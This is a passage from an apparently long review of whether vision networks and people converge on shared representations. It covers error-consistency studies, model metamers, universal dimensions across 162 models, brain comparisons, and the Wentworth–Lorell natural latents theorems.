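Athreya's battery, from August 2026, covers the newest models of these studies, testing 45 models on four tasks that involve Gestalt perception, in which people group parts into wholes. Only the silhouette task allows a comparison of errors. For that task, Athreya scored every model against ten people's answers to 80 of the 2020 silhouettes. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those 34 reached the human ceiling of 0.489.

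The table shows those four, three other models from the same product lines, and their results on a separate task, choosing the odd one out among three photographed objects:

| Model | Silhouette accuracy | κ with people | Agreement on odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.489 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.460 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85% | 0.493 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 | 56% |
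| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.329 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.389 | 48% |

A model could exceed the ceiling without being especially humanlike, because matching the average of ten people may be easier than matching one of them. To check this, Athreya compared each person with the average of the other nine. The mean κ was 0.487, almost the same as the ceiling, and the most typical person scored 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589, which is within the human range.

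Chance is a more serious concern. With only eighty pictures, the scores have wide intervals, and some of the 45 models would score above the ceiling by luck. But the same uncertainty applies to the ten models that scored within 0.05 below it. The number of models that truly match people on this task could be smaller than four or considerably larger.

If the results hold up, they undermine the claim that highly capable models must see differently from people. All four models beat average human accuracy, yet failed on much the same silhouettes as people. The models came from two companies, so the result doesn't depend on one training recipe.

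The results also don't show that the gap is closing steadily. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.6, and the small differences in their accuracy cannot explain the fall. Success on silhouettes also didn't carry over to other tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people about the odd object in only 39% and 40% of trials, while a model that always picked the same position would have scored 39%. The best model on that task, GPT-5.5, reached only about two-thirds of the ceiling.

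The battery scores models only against people, so it can't show whether the four have left a machine cluster or whether the models below the ceiling still form one.

### Inputs that drive machines apart

The strongest evidence that machines also differ from one another comes from metamers, which in colour science are physically different lights that look identical to a person, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced in one layer of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. The later layers therefore responded to both images almost identically, and the network gave them the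 same label.

If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object in the adjusted image. They usually could when the image was adjusted for an early layer. But when it was adjusted for the last layers of ten standard networks, people did little better than chance at choosing the object's category from 16 options, and many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels.

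Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise the ones that people couldn't recognise. If the networks shared a way of processing images that people lack, they should have recognised these metamers. Most other networks failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, for example. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised too.

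Much of what separates a network from people also separates it from other networks. Consistent with this, adversarial training made metamers more recognisable both to people and to other networks. Feather and colleagues infer that the training removes some of the quirks specific to a network. Even so, many late-layer metamers remained unrecognisable to people.

This result and the high κ between networks can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose one network recognises a ball by its outline and another by its shading. In photographs the two cues nearly always occur together, so the networks agree, and both will misclassify a picture that obscures both cues. A metamer for the first network has to preserve only the outline, so the shading can turn into noise, and the second network will then no longer recognise a ball.

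Error consistency (κ) measures how often networks fail on the same pictures in a given set. Metamers reveal differences between networks that those pictures may never expose, so networks can have a high κ and still use different features. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the metamers are evidence against the strongest form of machine convergence, in which networks keep and discard the same information. They are weaker evidence about whether networks share concepts for the objects that actually appear in their inputs.

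Reznik, Sipper and colleagues searched for disagreement more directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). They used an image generator to produce pictures that split four adversarially trained classifiers, so that one might label a picture a lion while another labelled it a frog. Such pictures were easy to find. Eight attempts for each combination of classifiers and categories produced 991 of the 1,008 images the study needed.

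Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority view of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Each classifier predicted it about half the time on the pictures designed to split it from another. The average over classifiers had to be close to 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and a person had to agree with exactly one of them. Any one classifier could still have scored well above that, but none of the four did clearly better than the others, with scores from 48.6% to 51.3%.

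A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This confirms a gap between machines and people on pictures chosen because machines disagree about them, but it doesn't establish how often machines disagree on ordinary images.

### Both kinds of agreement on the same current models

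The 2020 and 2021 studies tested the pattern directly by measuring, on the same pictures, how well the vision networks of their day agreed with one another, how well they agreed with people, and how well people agreed with each other. No recent vision study appears to have repeated this test on current models, though three studies from 2026 come close.

*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), on physical reasoning about videos, reports all three kinds of κ. But its "model–model" figure compares runs of the same model with different random seeds, so it measures how consistent a model is with itself. That is a much easier standard than agreement with a differently built model.

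*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compares how four commercial systems read the directions of symbols on eye charts. All four gave the same answer for only 31.8% of the symbols in their fast mode and 43.8% in their slower reasoning mode. These figures are weak evidence of poor convergence, because the systems differed greatly in skill. In fast mode, GPT was right about 97% of the time and Gemini about 43%, so all four could have agreed on the correct answer for at most about 43% of the symbols. The figures also measure raw agreement and, unlike κ, do not correct for accuracy.

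*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) is the closest match to this pattern. It measures how far language models agree beyond chance with one another and with human readers. Pairs of models agreed with each other about 3.6 times as much as the human ceiling. Their agreement rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026, though some of that rise reflects the larger share of frontier models in the 2026 sample.

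In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that more capable models agree more with other models but not with readers. When they measured the trend, they found that both kinds of agreement rose with capability, and they withdrew the claim. Four models scored slightly above the human ceiling for agreement with readers, but sampling error could explain the difference. If vision models behaved the same way, they could agree with people as much as people agree with each other and still agree far more with one another. High agreement among machines would then not be evidence that human vision lies outside the attractor.

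## Evidence that people share what the machines have in common

Another group of studies splits each network's representation into parts and identifies which parts other networks also have. The parts that many networks share resemble human and monkey vision more than the parts peculiar to one network do. If that holds generally, people share at least some of what networks converge on.

The most detailed of these studies, by Mahner and colleagues, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The models included convolutional networks and transformers, trained on images with labels, images with captions, or images alone.

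### Splitting a network into dimensions

The method begins by turning each network into a table of similarities. For pictures i and j, with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ from the layer just before the output, the similarity is

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

This equals 1 when the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The researchers then approximated each table by giving every picture 50 numbers, none of them negative:

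Sᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀.

Each of the 50 is a dimension, and wᵢₖ is the strength of dimension k in picture i. Suppose one dimension stands for food and another for redness. A strawberry might score 0.8 for food and 0.5 for redness, a tomato 0.7 and 0.5, and a fire engine 0 and 0.5. The strawberry's similarity to the tomato is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.81, while its similarity to the fire engine is only 0.25. Because no strength is negative, dimensions can only add to a similarity, which makes them easier to interpret.

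The researchers then tested whether each dimension recurs in other networks. Every dimension is a list of 22,248 scores for the same pictures, so they could compare any two using the squared cosine of the angle between them. They matched the 50 dimensions of one network one-to-one with the 50 of another, choosing the pairing with the best total match. They corrected for chance matches by shuffling the pictures, as Gröger and colleagues did. A dimension's universality is its average corrected match across all the other networks. A universality near 1 would mean that nearly every network has the same dimension, and one near 0 would mean that its matches are no better than chance.

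This test is strict because it pairs dimensions one to one. If one network has a single dimension for animals and another has separate dimensions for birds and mammals, the match will be poor, even though either network's information about animals could be computed from the other's.

### What the shared dimensions contain

To find out what the dimensions meant, Mahner and colleagues showed online raters the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Raters mostly saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the pictures shared an object or concept, sometimes along with a similar appearance. A dimension for prepared food scored 0.30, and one for plants scored 0.29. A dimension for round, dial-like objects scored 0.15, and one whose top pictures were a mix of animals,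 tools and people scored 0.01.

This is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. The unrecognisable dimensions are mostly the ones that other networks lack.

But they are probably not just noise from the method. When the researchers factorised a single network repeatedly from different starting points, three-quarters of all dimensions matched across runs with a corrected score of at least 0.75. So at least half of the dimensions with below-median universality must be that stable. Those dimensions describe something real about a network, even if people cannot say what it is.

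### Predicting monkeys and people

Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to linearly predict recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. Networks with higher average universality predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models. In a layer about nine-tenths of the way through each network, the correlation was 0.91. If networks had converged on a way of seeing that excludes primates, their universal dimensions should have predicted primate vision no better than the others did.

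The human data were nearly 4.6 million odd-one-out choices, which were compared with the networks' choices without fitting anything. More universal networks again agreed better with people, with a correlation of 0.76.

A correlation across networks could reflect some other difference between them. For example, 25 of the networks had each learned a single narrow task, such as removing noise from a picture, and had low universality. If they also predicted biology badly, they would strengthen the correlation. A comparison within each network avoids this problem. The researchers divided every network's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal and tested each half alone. The more universal half matched people's choice of the odd one out in 42% of trials and the less universal half in 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more universal half also predicted the monkey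 recordings significantly better.

These percentages are low. Avitan and Golan put the human ceiling at 67.8% on the same collection of judgments, so the universal half covers only about a quarter of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Part of the shortfall may come from networks giving different weights to dimensions that people also have. As it stands, the result supports the claim that the shared part is more human than the rest, but it doesn't show that the shared part is close to human.

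Three further checks bear on how to read these correlations.

Many of the networks learned to sort photographs into human categories, so they might agree largely because they share labels. When Mahner and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each network's dimensions followed object categories, the correlation with the monkey recordings stayed at 0.76, while the correlation with human choices fell to 0.58. So categories explain some of the agreement with people and apparently none of the agreement with monkeys. It is unknown whether the networks also arrange pictures within a category in the same way, because twelve photographs per category were too few to measure this. This matters because Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models differ in how they arrange items within a category.

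Untrained networks complicate the human result. Networks with random weights share some dimensions because they process the same pictures in similar ways. Among these networks, universality also correlated with agreement with people (0.67), although that agreement averaged only 35%, barely above chance. A high correlation between universality and agreement with people therefore doesn't require learning. The monkey result is more convincing because, among untrained networks, universality was unrelated to how well they predicted the recordings (a correlation of 0.06).

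The third check measured the effect of changing networks instead of comparing them. If people lacked what the networks have in common, making a network more human should make it less like other networks. The researchers examined nine models that had received further training to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from an average of 0.20 to 0.26, and agreement with human choices rose from 48% to 58%. Making these networks more like people also made them more like other networks, most of which had not been trained on similarity judgments.

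That is good evidence against an attractor that excludes people, but the rise in universality could have another cause. The nine models learned the human judgments from a teacher network that had already been adjusted to match people, and copying any good network might raise a model's universality. Training the same nine models to copy the teacher as it was before that adjustment would show how much of the rise came from the human judgments.

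### How much the networks share

The shared part is modest. The highest universality score among all 8,100 dimensions was 0.54, and the average network scored 0.20. When the factorisation is repeated on the same network, the median dimension matches itself with a score of 0.84. The best dimension reaches 64% of that ceiling, and the average network reaches less than a quarter of it. Retraining the network from scratch, instead of repeating only the factorisation, would probably lower the ceiling and make the shared part look larger.

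The universal dimensions also don't dominate a network's geometry. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the similarity table. The correlation between this loss and the removed dimension's universality was only 0.01. Model-specific dimensions therefore contribute as much to the similarity table as universal ones do, and there is no reason to expect a randomly chosen feature of such a network to be a human concept.

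Universality also had no reliable relation to ImageNet accuracy or to the number of parameters. This is some evidence against the idea that networks converge as they improve. By this measure, better networks agree with each other about as much as worse ones do, so we shouldn't expect scaling up a vision network to give it more of the shared, human-like dimensions.

The study concludes that no single choice of architecture, objective or data explains universality. Among networks trained to classify ImageNet, architecture made no significant difference, and neither did a much larger set of labelled images. Universality was lower in the 25 networks trained on single tasks, which all had the same architecture and images. Their averages by type of task were between 0.05 and 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for all models, and those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. In a separate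 comparison of four networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.06 and two trained on varied objects scored about 0.10. A learner seems to need a broad task and varied images to acquire much of what the networks have in common.

Finally, the choice of models and pictures favours a human-like result. Engineers built these models for tasks that people find useful, and the pictures show everyday objects from a list of human nouns. The models' rankings were fairly similar on a second collection with cluttered backgrounds and odd viewpoints (a correlation of 0.81), but that collection also shows household objects. Nobody has run this analysis on pictures for which people have no ready concepts, such as micrographs of unfamiliar materials, where machine-only dimensions would be more likely to appear.

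### Earlier evidence from human brains

Studies of monkeys and of odd-one-out choices give indirect evidence about human vision. But Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had already found a similar pattern in brain scans of eight people who viewed the same 872 photographs.

Their dimensions were principal components, which are directions in a layer's activity, ordered by how much the activity varies along them and uncorrelated with one another. For each component, the researchers tried to predict its value on each photograph from the activity of another network, using a weighted sum. The component's universality was the median success across the other networks, measured as a correlation between predicted and actual values. They then tried to predict the same component from each person's brain activity, and called the average success its brain similarity.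 They did this separately for four sets of networks:

| What differed between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | After controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

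Most components were found in only one network and were absent from the brain. A small number scored high on both universality and similarity to the brain. Very few were brain-like without being universal. This is striking because an unusual architecture or task that happened to suit human vision would have produced such components.

The correlations in the last column control for each component's rank by size. A component along which activity varies a great deal is easier to predict from anything, including a noisy brain scan, so size alone could make it look both universal and human. The control roughly halved the correlations, but they remained well above zero. The study by Mahner and colleagues also suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Its universal dimensions contributed no more to the similarity table than the others did, but still predicted monkeys and people better.

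As the table shows, untrained networks had the strongest correlation, but their shared components were much less brain-like than those of trained networks and mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark. In a late layer of the trained networks, the hundred most universal components grouped photographs into clusters such as people, sports, animals and food. Their geometry correlated at 0.37 with that of captions for the same photographs, compared with 0.00 for the hundred least universal components.

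Chen and Bonner also kept only the ten most universal components of each network, then only five, and compared the reduced network's geometry with that of the brain. Discarding the thousands of other components hardly weakened the match, and for trained networks it strengthened the match slightly. One interpretation is that networks and people share a few broad distinctions and little else. Another is that they may share more, but this comparison detects only broad distinctions.

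Networks can share dimensions that humans lack. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count the red pixels in an image would all share a useless feature that the brain probably doesn't have. The overlap with human vision is therefore a finding about conventional networks trained on natural photographs, and other kinds of learner might not show it. Researchers also still disagree about the features that networks don't share. A session at CCN (2025), a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, addressed whether those features must be unlike the brain.

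According to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), Hosseini and colleagues (*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, 2024) divided a fixed set of stimuli into those that models represent similarly and those that models represent differently. The stimuli that models represented most differently were also those on which models and human brains diverged. This complements the work on dimensions by locating the gap between machines and people in particular inputs. The metamer experiments of Feather and colleagues suggest the same. But the labels are relative to the set, so an image that counts as high-agreement in one collection could count as low-agreement in another.

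### What people share beyond the core

These results all concern whether people have the dimensions that networks share. The hope that machines learn human concepts by default also depends on how much of human perception the networks capture. Networks could share five or ten dimensions, all of them also found in people, and still miss most of human vision.

People's brains seem to share much more than a few prominent dimensions of visual response. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* aligned brain responses across individuals and found shared structure in a very wide range of dimensions, from those that account for most of the activity to those that account for very little. On that evidence, comparisons that rely on only those few prominent dimensions miss most of the visual information in the brain.

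In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) learned a compact code for each of eight people's brain activity, using photographs that only that person had seen. They then looked for a rotation that would map one person's code onto another's, using only the shape of the two sets of points. On 515 new photographs, the rotated code for a photograph was closest to the other person's code for the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. So people's representations match closely enough to identify a single photograph.

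The researchers also mapped each person's brain activity into the features of existing vision models and compared people there. The overall geometry agreed slightly better between people than it had under direct rotation (0.67 to 0.73, against 0.63), but the correct photograph ranked first only 44% to 48% of the time. The mapping preserved the broad arrangement but lost much of the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another.

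That could mean that people share details which vision models leave out, or that the translation is faulty. Even when Marcos-Manchón and colleagues compared a person with the same person on a second viewing, the model-based codes identified the right photograph only 26% to 32% of the time. Their own method, which they designed to ignore differences between repeated viewings, did so 82% of the time. Each test also used the features of a single model, so none measured what the networks have in common.

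### A human-like core and a less human remainder

These findings need to be reconciled with the report by Linsley and colleagues that, past about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks no longer predict primate vision better and may predict it worse. If the shared dimensions are the primate-like ones, and good networks share them, it is unclear why greater accuracy doesn't improve the predictions.

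The two fit together if a representation has a core, which many networks and people share, and a remainder that differs from human vision. Improvement could then leave the core alone and act on the remainder. Suppose a core of size 1 is common to a network and a person, the person's remainder also has size 1, and the network's remainder has size r. (Size here means variance, and the remainders have nothing in common with each other or with the core.) The similarity between the network and the person, measured as a cosine, is

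1 / √(2(1 + r)).

If r grows from 1 to 3 as the network improves, this falls from 0.50 to 0.35, although the network still contains the entire core. What happens between two such networks depends on whether their remainders are private or the same:

| Network's remainder | Similarity to a person | Similarity to another network, private remainders | Similarity to another network, same remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
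| r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| r = 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

In the last column, networks match one another perfectly while becoming less like people. This would mean that the networks share an attractor outside human vision, part of which is a human-like core. If everything outside that core is instead unique to each network, networks become less like both people and each other, and they share no attractor beyond the core.

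The evidence doesn't fit either version neatly. As networks become more accurate, average universality should fall if their private remainders grow and rise if a common machine remainder grows. Mahner and colleagues found neither. The remainder may instead stay about the same size while cues such as backgrounds and watermarks replace whatever human detail it once held. Their figures are compatible with this. Universality has a correlation of 0.74 with how well networks predict monkey cortex, so it accounts for about 55% of the variation, and something else, possibly including accuracy, accounts for the other 45%. A remainder could also be growing in ways that the 50 dimensions don't capture.

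These findings may conflict less than they appear to. The decline could be only a plateau, and the 162 models don't include EVA-02 or other highly accurate recent networks. The kind of picture also matters. The studies that found large gaps in error consistency mostly used silhouettes, distortions and mismatched textures, whereas the evidence for a human-like core comes from ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture usually indicate the same concept.

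Researchers could test the core-and-remainder reading by repeating the split into universal and specific halves on networks of widely varying accuracy, and plotting how well each half predicts people and monkeys. If the reading is right, the line for the universal half should be flat and the line for the specific half should fall past the turning point. If the universal half also declined, the core itself would be becoming less like primates. Much of the data already exists. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 models, and accuracy figures are available for 101 of them, but the most accurate recent networks are missing.

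To find out whether what lies outside the core is particular to each network or common to them all, researchers would need to remove the core from each network, then measure how well the remainders agree across networks and whether that agreement rises with accuracy. The comparison should include the altered pictures on which people and machines differ. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* proposes a method for scoring agreement across a population of models one image at a time, which would suit this test well. If networks agreed closely with one another on some images, and people agreed closely with one another on the same images, but the two groups differed, that would be direct evidence of a machine-only attractor.

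A further experiment would extract the dimensions that people share and check how many of them recur across networks. This would reveal human concepts missing from the networks' shared core, which analyzing the networks' dimensions alone cannot do. Researchers could also delete the core from a working network and see whether its answers change.

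## What the natural latents theorems guarantee

Two systems can make the same predictions while organising the world in completely different ways. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this point about scientific theories, and it applies equally to a person and a neural network. The comparisons of errors and dimensions above measure how similar two systems are, but they don't show whether one system's concepts are translatable, meaning that someone could compute them from the other system's internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that such a translation must exist under certain conditions.

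An earlier essay, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, explains the hope behind the theory, which is that simple conditions on one mind's concepts will let researchers draw conclusions about the inside of another. The essay acknowledges that a network's concepts might have no faithful mapping to a person's, but treats this as unlikely.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. These might be two patches of a picture, or one place at two times. Each agent's model contains a latent variable, which the agent never observes directly but uses to explain the observations. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ.

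Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on observables, meaning their models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. The agents may disagree about other observations, and their latents may be completely different, but they must divide what they see into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.

A latent mediates between the observations if they are independent once its value is known:

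P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of rolls of a die that may be biased. Many sixes in the first batch make sixes in the second more likely, but only because they suggest that the die favours six. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The bias is therefore a mediator, because it accounts for all the information that the batches share.

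A latent is redundant if each observation alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a bike's colour, which is visible in any small patch of a photograph of the bike.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. A chunk of 10¹⁸ molecules, which is a few dozen cubic millimetres of air, determines the temperature to about one part in a billion, so the temperature is very nearly redundant. It also mediates, because collisions have scrambled everything else. Someone who knows the temperature can infer nothing useful about the positions of molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

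Most other facts about the gas fail one of the conditions. The velocity of a particular molecule isn't redundant, because the other chunk doesn't reveal it. The fact that the gas is warmer than 20°C is usually redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the two chunks also share their exact temperature.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell prove in their first theorem that if Λ mediates between the observations and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, both observations contain Λ′, and whatever they share has to pass through Λ.

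For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Λ′. Independent quantities that vary will sometimes differ, as two dice do, so Λ′ can have only one value for each value of Λ.

Suppose, for example, that Bob has no notion of temperature and instead tracks every molecule in one chunk of the gas. His latent is a mediator because it contains all of X₁, so X₁ adds no information about X₂ once the latent is known. Alice's concept of temperature is therefore a function of Bob's latent.

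The theorem also tolerates small errors. Let H(Λ′ | Λ) be the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains once Λ is known, and let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the information that the observations still share at that point. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority result is almost redundant, because the batches usually agree, and seeing the second leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a more careful calculation halves that bound.

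### When a translation is guaranteed

The second theorem describes which latents are safe to translate. Suppose the agents agree on observables and both latents mediate. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the first theorem, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob might equally use X₂, so Alice's latent would also have to be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant by definition.

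A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator, because every other mediator contains it. It is also the largest possible redundant variable. If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's. One agent might describe a gas by its temperature and the other by the average energy of its molecules, but the two descriptions would carry the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that different systems are likely to converge on natural latents. A system with limited capacity would benefit from carrying the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single input would benefit from tracking redundant information. These are plausible reasons to expect convergence, but the theorems don't prove that it happens. They describe how two latents must be related if the conditions hold, and don't cover how systems learn.

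The second theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise a constant latent would count as translatable, because anything determines a constant. But the first theorem is enough for someone who only wants to find a human concept inside a machine. It requires the machine's latent to mediate and the human concept to be redundant, but the concept doesn't have to explain everything that the observations share.

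### Machines that match each other but not a person

Suppose a picture shows an object with a one-bit shape S (round or square) and a three-bit texture T (one of eight kinds). Two patches of the picture, X₁ and X₂, each reveal both the shape and the texture, and each has some details of its own. A person looking at the picture thinks only about shape, so the human latent is S. Every machine's latent is (S, T).

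The machfines' latents match perfectly, and each contains three bits that the person's latent lacks. The machine latent mediates because shape and texture are all that the patches have in common. Two patches of a round object still share a texture, so the human latent, S, doesn't mediate and the second theorem doesn't apply. But S is redundant, so by the first theorem it must be a function of the machine latent, in this case one that keeps S and ignores T.

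The machines can also differ from one another. Write each bit as +1 or −1, with T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the three bits of texture, and let all 16 combinations be equally common. The table compares a person with three machines, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar their geometries are:

| System | Internal variables | CKA with the person | CKA with machine A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | S | 1.00 | 0.50 |
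| Machine A | S, T₁, T₂, T₃ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Machine B | S, 3T₁, 3T₂, 3T₃ | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Machine C | S × T₁, T₁, T₂, T₃ | 0.00 | 0.75 |

By this measure the machines form a cluster that excludes the person, yet all three contain the person's concept in full. In machines A and B it is the first variable. In machine C it is the product of the first two variables, because T₁ × T₁ is always 1. A machine's geometry can therefore diverge widely from the person's even when its variables translate perfectly into the person's concept.

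People need that direction of translation to find a human concept inside a machine and use it to specify a goal. The reverse translation fails because shape carries no information about texture, so a person with only the concept S couldn't follow everything the machine represents.

The guarantee depends on the machine's latent mediating almost perfectly. Suppose a fourth machine tracks only T. The two patches still share one bit that T doesn't explain, the shape. The error bound then permits one bit of uncertainty about S, which is all the information S contains. Even if two patches share 1,000 bits and a machine accounts for 999 of them, the theorem allows the missing bit to be the concept that people care about.

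### A concept that no single patch reveals

Redundancy can also fail on the human side. Suppose a picture has a left patch and a right patch, each independently black or white at random, and the person's concept is whether the two colours differ (the XOR of two bits). Someone who sees only one patch learns nothing about whether the colours differ, so the concept isn't redundant.

Since the patches are independent, they share no information for a latent to explain, so a constant latent mediates perfectly. It is also redundant, because its value is known without looking at either patch. A machine with this latent predicts the patches as well as anyone could and agrees with the person about every observable. It satisfies the conditions of both theorems, but its latent contains no information about the human concept, even though someone could still compute that concept from the two raw patches.

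Many ordinary concepts depend on relations between parts. Half a face doesn't show whether the face is symmetrical, and one object doesn't show how many others are in the room.

A different choice of observations can restore the guarantee. Let X₁ be the whole picture and X₂ a caption that always states whether the colours match. Either observation alone now reveals whether they match, so any latent that mediates between pictures and captions must determine this too. Whether the theorems guarantee that a latent captures a relational concept therefore depends on which observations the machine models. A system that models pictures together with their descriptions has to preserve more human concepts than one that models only the dependence between neighbouring patches.

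### Whether human concepts are natural latents

The theorems don't establish that everyday concepts meet the conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that "dog" does, at least approximately. Two separate random samples of a few thousand dogs are each large enough to reveal the general statistical properties of dogs, so those properties are nearly redundant. If the samples are otherwise independent, those properties also mediate between them.

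This is a reasonable account of how different minds could agree on what dogs are like. But it starts with two groups of dogs, so something has already separated dogs from wolves and foxes. It also makes the natural latent a description of dogs in general. Recognising that a particular animal is a dog is a separate problem, in which the observations might be the animal's head and tail.

Noise can also rule out exact redundancy for every variable except a constant. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects the two conditions to results in information theory from the 1970s. Suppose both patches record the same random bit, but 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the record in one of them. The patches still share about 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant can be read with certainty from each patch alone, as exact redundancy requires.

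There is no longer an exact natural latent, but a very good approximate one remains. If the latent is the bit recorded in the clean patch, it mediates exactly, and the noisy patch leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

For quantities that vary continuously, the errors can be larger. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) imagines Alice and Bob watching the same room through different cameras. For any latent, it measures how much each camera would add to what the other reveals about the latent, and proves that these two amounts are linked to the mediation error:

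I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The first two terms on the right measure how much more information the latent carries than the cameras share. The last term is the shared information that the latent does not explain. If the two views follow a joint normal distribution and the latent explains all of their correlation, each camera must lack some information about the latent. The missing amount approaches half a bit as the views become more alike, but it is zero if they are identical.

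A biased die shows where the half bit comes from. If Alice and Bob each have the same large number of rolls, adding Bob's doubles Alice's sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. This gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however many rolls she already had. The problem is smaller if the latent can leave a little correlation unexplained, and for two very similar views, the best compromise brings both kinds of error down to about a fifth of a bit.

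These limits apply when a single latent has to satisfy both conditions. They matter less for finding a human concept in a machine, because the concept and the machine's latent can be different variables. For example, a coin's exact bias is never perfectly redundant, but whether the coin favours heads nearly always is. Many human concepts are similarly coarse and can be close to redundant while the machine's much finer latent mediates.

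*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) extends the analysis to views that share many features, some more strongly correlated than others. When the allowed error is limited, the best shared latent keeps the strongly correlated features and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely. This suggests that two observers with increasingly different views would lose shared concepts one component at a time. So far the result covers only normal distributions, which the essay treats as a toy case.

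The 2025 theorems require each observation to determine the latent almost completely. A weaker definition, the stochastic natural latent, only requires that the second observation add little to what the first reveals about the latent. The last digits of a coin's bias can meet this weaker requirement even though they remain uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly deterministic one exists with similar errors. They posted a proof in 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid, and a new proof followed a year later. The strict definition therefore excludes less than it appears to, though neither definition shows that a given human concept qualifies.

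### Approximate agreement on observables

The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that systems make exactly the same predictions about observables, which real systems never do. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged this weakness in 2024 with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

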